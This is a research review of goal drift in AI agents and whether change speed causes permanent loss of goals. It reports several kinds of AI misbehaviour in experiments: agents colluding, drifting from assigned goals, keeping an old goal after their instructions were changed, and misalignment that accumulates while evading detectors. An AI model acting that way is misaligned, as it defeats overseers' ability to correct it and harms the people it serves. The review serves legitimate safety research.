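Tests of agents' memory have included slow and sudden changes, but they have not applied the same change at both speeds. The system in *RGMem* (2025) keeps a profile of its user. It retained old preferences through nearly 400 turns of slowly changing dialogue, then reorganized the profile within about 70 turns. It adapted quickly after an abrupt reversal, but the abrupt dialogue also contained more conflicting evidence, so speed was not the only difference. *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (2026) uses sudden changes for two of its tasks and a smoothly moving target for a third.

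### Goals that were never lost

An agent can fail in a new environment because it never had the intended goal. In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, training instils a different goal that still produces the right behaviour in training. Suppose an agent is trained to collect a coin in rooms where the coin is always beside the right-hand wall. If it then ignores a coin in the middle of the room and walks to the wall, it may have been seeking the wall all along.

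Slowing the change would not help such an agent, because moving the coin a little further from the wall each day would only reveal the same goal more gradually. Researchers therefore need to tell the two goals apart under the original conditions before they test for R-tipping. They can do this by moving the coin briefly and checking that the agent follows it.

### Drift that feedback drives

The experiments in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) match R-tipping less closely than the title suggests. Agents were given maths problems and could either use a tool, which subtracted 0.7 units from their reward, or reason directly, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On an easy problem that the agent can solve either way, skipping the tool doubles the net reward from 0.5 to 1.

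The weights stayed fixed after initial training, but each agent's record of easy problems grew. The researchers then tested each agent on hard problems. For a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool, tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent over five rounds, and accuracy from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6 to 47.1 per cent.

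Han and colleagues describe this as a tipping point and place the sharpest drop in the Qwen models between the second and third rounds. In their own figures, however, none of the three Qwen versions had its largest fall there, and tool use in the reinforcement-trained version declined at every round, fastest in the first. The experiment varied how much experience the agent had, not how quickly a fixed change arrived. Since every easy problem rewards skipping the tool, spreading the problems out would not obviously protect the habit of using it.

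The second experiment more closely resembles a system with two stable states. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. Colluders gained 20 per cent if enough of them joined in and lost 20 per cent otherwise, while the rest kept what they had. When collusion needed only two or four participants to succeed, it spread over three rounds, even among models trained against it. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged it, often almost completely.

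This kind of feedback can sustain two norms, since colluding is beneficial only if others do it too. But the required number stayed constant within each simulation, so no external condition changed. Raising or lowering it during play, at several speeds, would test for R-tipping.

### Switches at a fixed level

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, predict when a model's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. They represent the conversation by a list of numbers, C, taken from the model's internal activity. B and D are the corresponding averages for six desirable and six undesirable sample phrases. The prediction depends on

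x = C · (D − B)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If x is positive, the theory predicts undesirable output immediately. If x is negative, the model starts with desirable output, but its words are added to the conversation and may later raise x above zero.

The researchers tested three contentious prompts, such as whether the Earth is flat, on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. In 19 of the 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or later. The prompt did not change during a run, so these switches to undesirable output happen under constant outside conditions, when the model's own output crosses a fixed boundary.

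They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. A larger share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation raised the odds of an undesirable reply (odds ratio 4.7, where 1 means no effect). An undesirable user message just before the reply also raised the odds (2.7), but conversation length made no detectable difference (1.04). They did not control how fast the conversations changed. Their measure of earlier content also ignores timing, since ten undesirable messages in a row count the same as ten scattered ones.

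*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the theory to models with many layers. In its simplified version, the output switches when the original prompt's contribution to the model's internal state shrinks to a critical level. Huo and Johnson report the same score of 19 out of 21 on the same seven models, so this is not a second independent test. They did not vary the speed of an outside change either, though x could be a useful measure of position in an experiment that did.

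### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goals more directly with a simulated investment fund. They told agents either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received news and emails that favored the opposite goal but didn't order them to change. Four models drifted to some degree. On a scale from 0 to 1, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told simply to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. More forceful instructions reduced drift considerably.

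In another setting, Arike and colleagues had agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to their main one. The longer the temporary phase, the more the agents drifted from their main goal afterwards. This suggests that an accumulated record makes behaviour slow to change, which R-tipping would need. But the switch back happened in a single step in every run, so the experiment did not test whether the speed of the switch matters.

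Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o-mini. They then let the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Over the next ten steps, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned fully to the assigned goal.

The takeover is the best sign so far that an agent's context could hold two stable behaviours. With the same goal and the same kind of pressure, models that stayed on course when continuing their own record often failed to get back on course when given a drifted one. But ten steps are too few to show that the second behaviour is permanent. Handing over a drifted record also moves the state directly, like pushing the ball over the hilltop, so it doesn't test the effect of the speed of outside change.

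Menon and colleagues also rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 steps, replacing a profit goal with an emissions goal. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. Agents that failed to adapt therefore kept their old goal rather than losing it. The instructions always changed abruptly, so the experiment did not test whether the speed of the change mattered.

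Some of the measured drift may not be a change of goal. After some switches, agents put new money into the right companies but failed to sell their old shares, so their portfolios could lag even after their choices had changed.

### Whether correction can keep pace

People can also correct an agent while it is in use. Paul Christiano has argued that corrigible agents, which accept and assist correction, lie in a broad basin of attraction. An agent that only roughly understands its overseers' preferences can still recognize that they would want it to understand those preferences better. It would therefore help them remove its remaining errors, and its successors would become more corrigible.

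*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstraction for engineers testing a design and finding, understanding and fixing its problems. On that reading, much of the basin's pull comes from the engineers, and its strength depends on how quickly they can work.

A more capable agent faces new choices, so what counts as corrigible behaviour may change as its abilities grow. If that standard changes faster than overseers can find and fix errors, the agent could leave the basin even though slower growth would have been safe. No one appears to have published a derivation of this critical rate or shown that such a basin exists in a real agent.

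*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, makes the closest argument. It considers an agent whose long-term memory keeps changing its values while developers repeatedly correct the misalignment they can detect. Each round of correction leaves the undetected cases in place. In a toy model of training, correction also makes the detector less reliable, so misalignment builds up while the detector's readings remain reassuring.

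If the detectors are fixed, the damage depends on the number of modifications, and making them more slowly only delays it, so this is not R-tipping. The argument also assumes that training can move a model from aligned to covertly misaligned weights without worsening its performance. Nothing would then pull the model back, so alignment would not be a stable state.

How fast models drift matters once developers keep improving their detectors. Clymer and colleagues call this a race and say drift might outpace the detectors, because models may get better at hiding misalignment and longer memories may make them drift faster.

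One counterargument they give is that selection removes agents that drift quickly and leaves the more stable ones. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, alignment therefore declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps, though the amount lost depended on how common stable agents were at the start. They add that many people keep roughly the same values for years, and that more capable AI can do more of the work of finding and correcting drift. They think their hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents.

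The last reply can be expressed with the lag formula, v/k. If faster AI progress doubles both the speed at which new errors appear (v) and the rate at which overseers correct them (k), the lag stays the same. But if correction has to wait for human reviewers who work no faster than before, only v doubles, and the lag doubles with it.

### The same change over different numbers of steps

A direct test would change an agent's environment by the same amount at several speeds, without changing its instructions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes a suitable kind of change, which breaks an assumption behind a successful strategy but keeps the objective the same and the task solvable.

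For example, an agent could use a meter to work out which supplier has the lowest emissions, and buy parts from that supplier. The meter's scale then shifts, though the agent can still work out the new scale from other information. The cleanest supplier is usually also the cheapest. If the agent loses track of the scale, it might start buying on price, fill its record with those purchases and keep buying that way.

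Researchers would first need to establish three things:

- At the original scale, the agent chooses a clean supplier over a cheaper, dirtier one. This rules out a price-seeking goal that was there from the start.
- At each intermediate scale, held fixed, an agent that has been choosing clean suppliers continues to do so and returns to them after a small disturbance.
- At the final scale, an agent that takes over a long record of price-based purchases continues to buy on price. If it returns to clean suppliers, there may be no second state for it to tip into.

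In the main runs, the scale would shift over 1, 10, 100 or 300 steps. Every shift would end at step 400, and the scale would then stay constant for another 400 steps. If the agent remembers only its last 50 steps, its record of the shift is gone by step 450. If it still buys on price at step 800, only its later purchases are sustaining the habit. Any permanent notes would need a separate check, because they could preserve the confusion.

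The constant period has to be long because slow recovery could look like permanent loss in a short test. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), agents with a slowly changing artificial mood did not recover before the dialogue ended, even though the characters had reconciled.

Each run also needs a comparison in which the scale never shifts. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) provides a model, in which the most reliable tools change without notice in one branch of a session and stay the same in another. Researchers would need many repeats, because about 35 per cent of Kaplanski's paired runs ended in different groups without any inserted text. To test the agent's goal along the way without leaving a trace in its record, they could copy its context and offer the copy a cheap but dirty supplier, as Ding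 and colleagues do with their questions.

The outcomes mean the same as in the fine-tuning experiment. The agent has R-tipped if slow shifts preserve its goal and fast ones permanently replace it with buying on price. If the agent learns, changing its learning rate would again help to distinguish lag from other causes.
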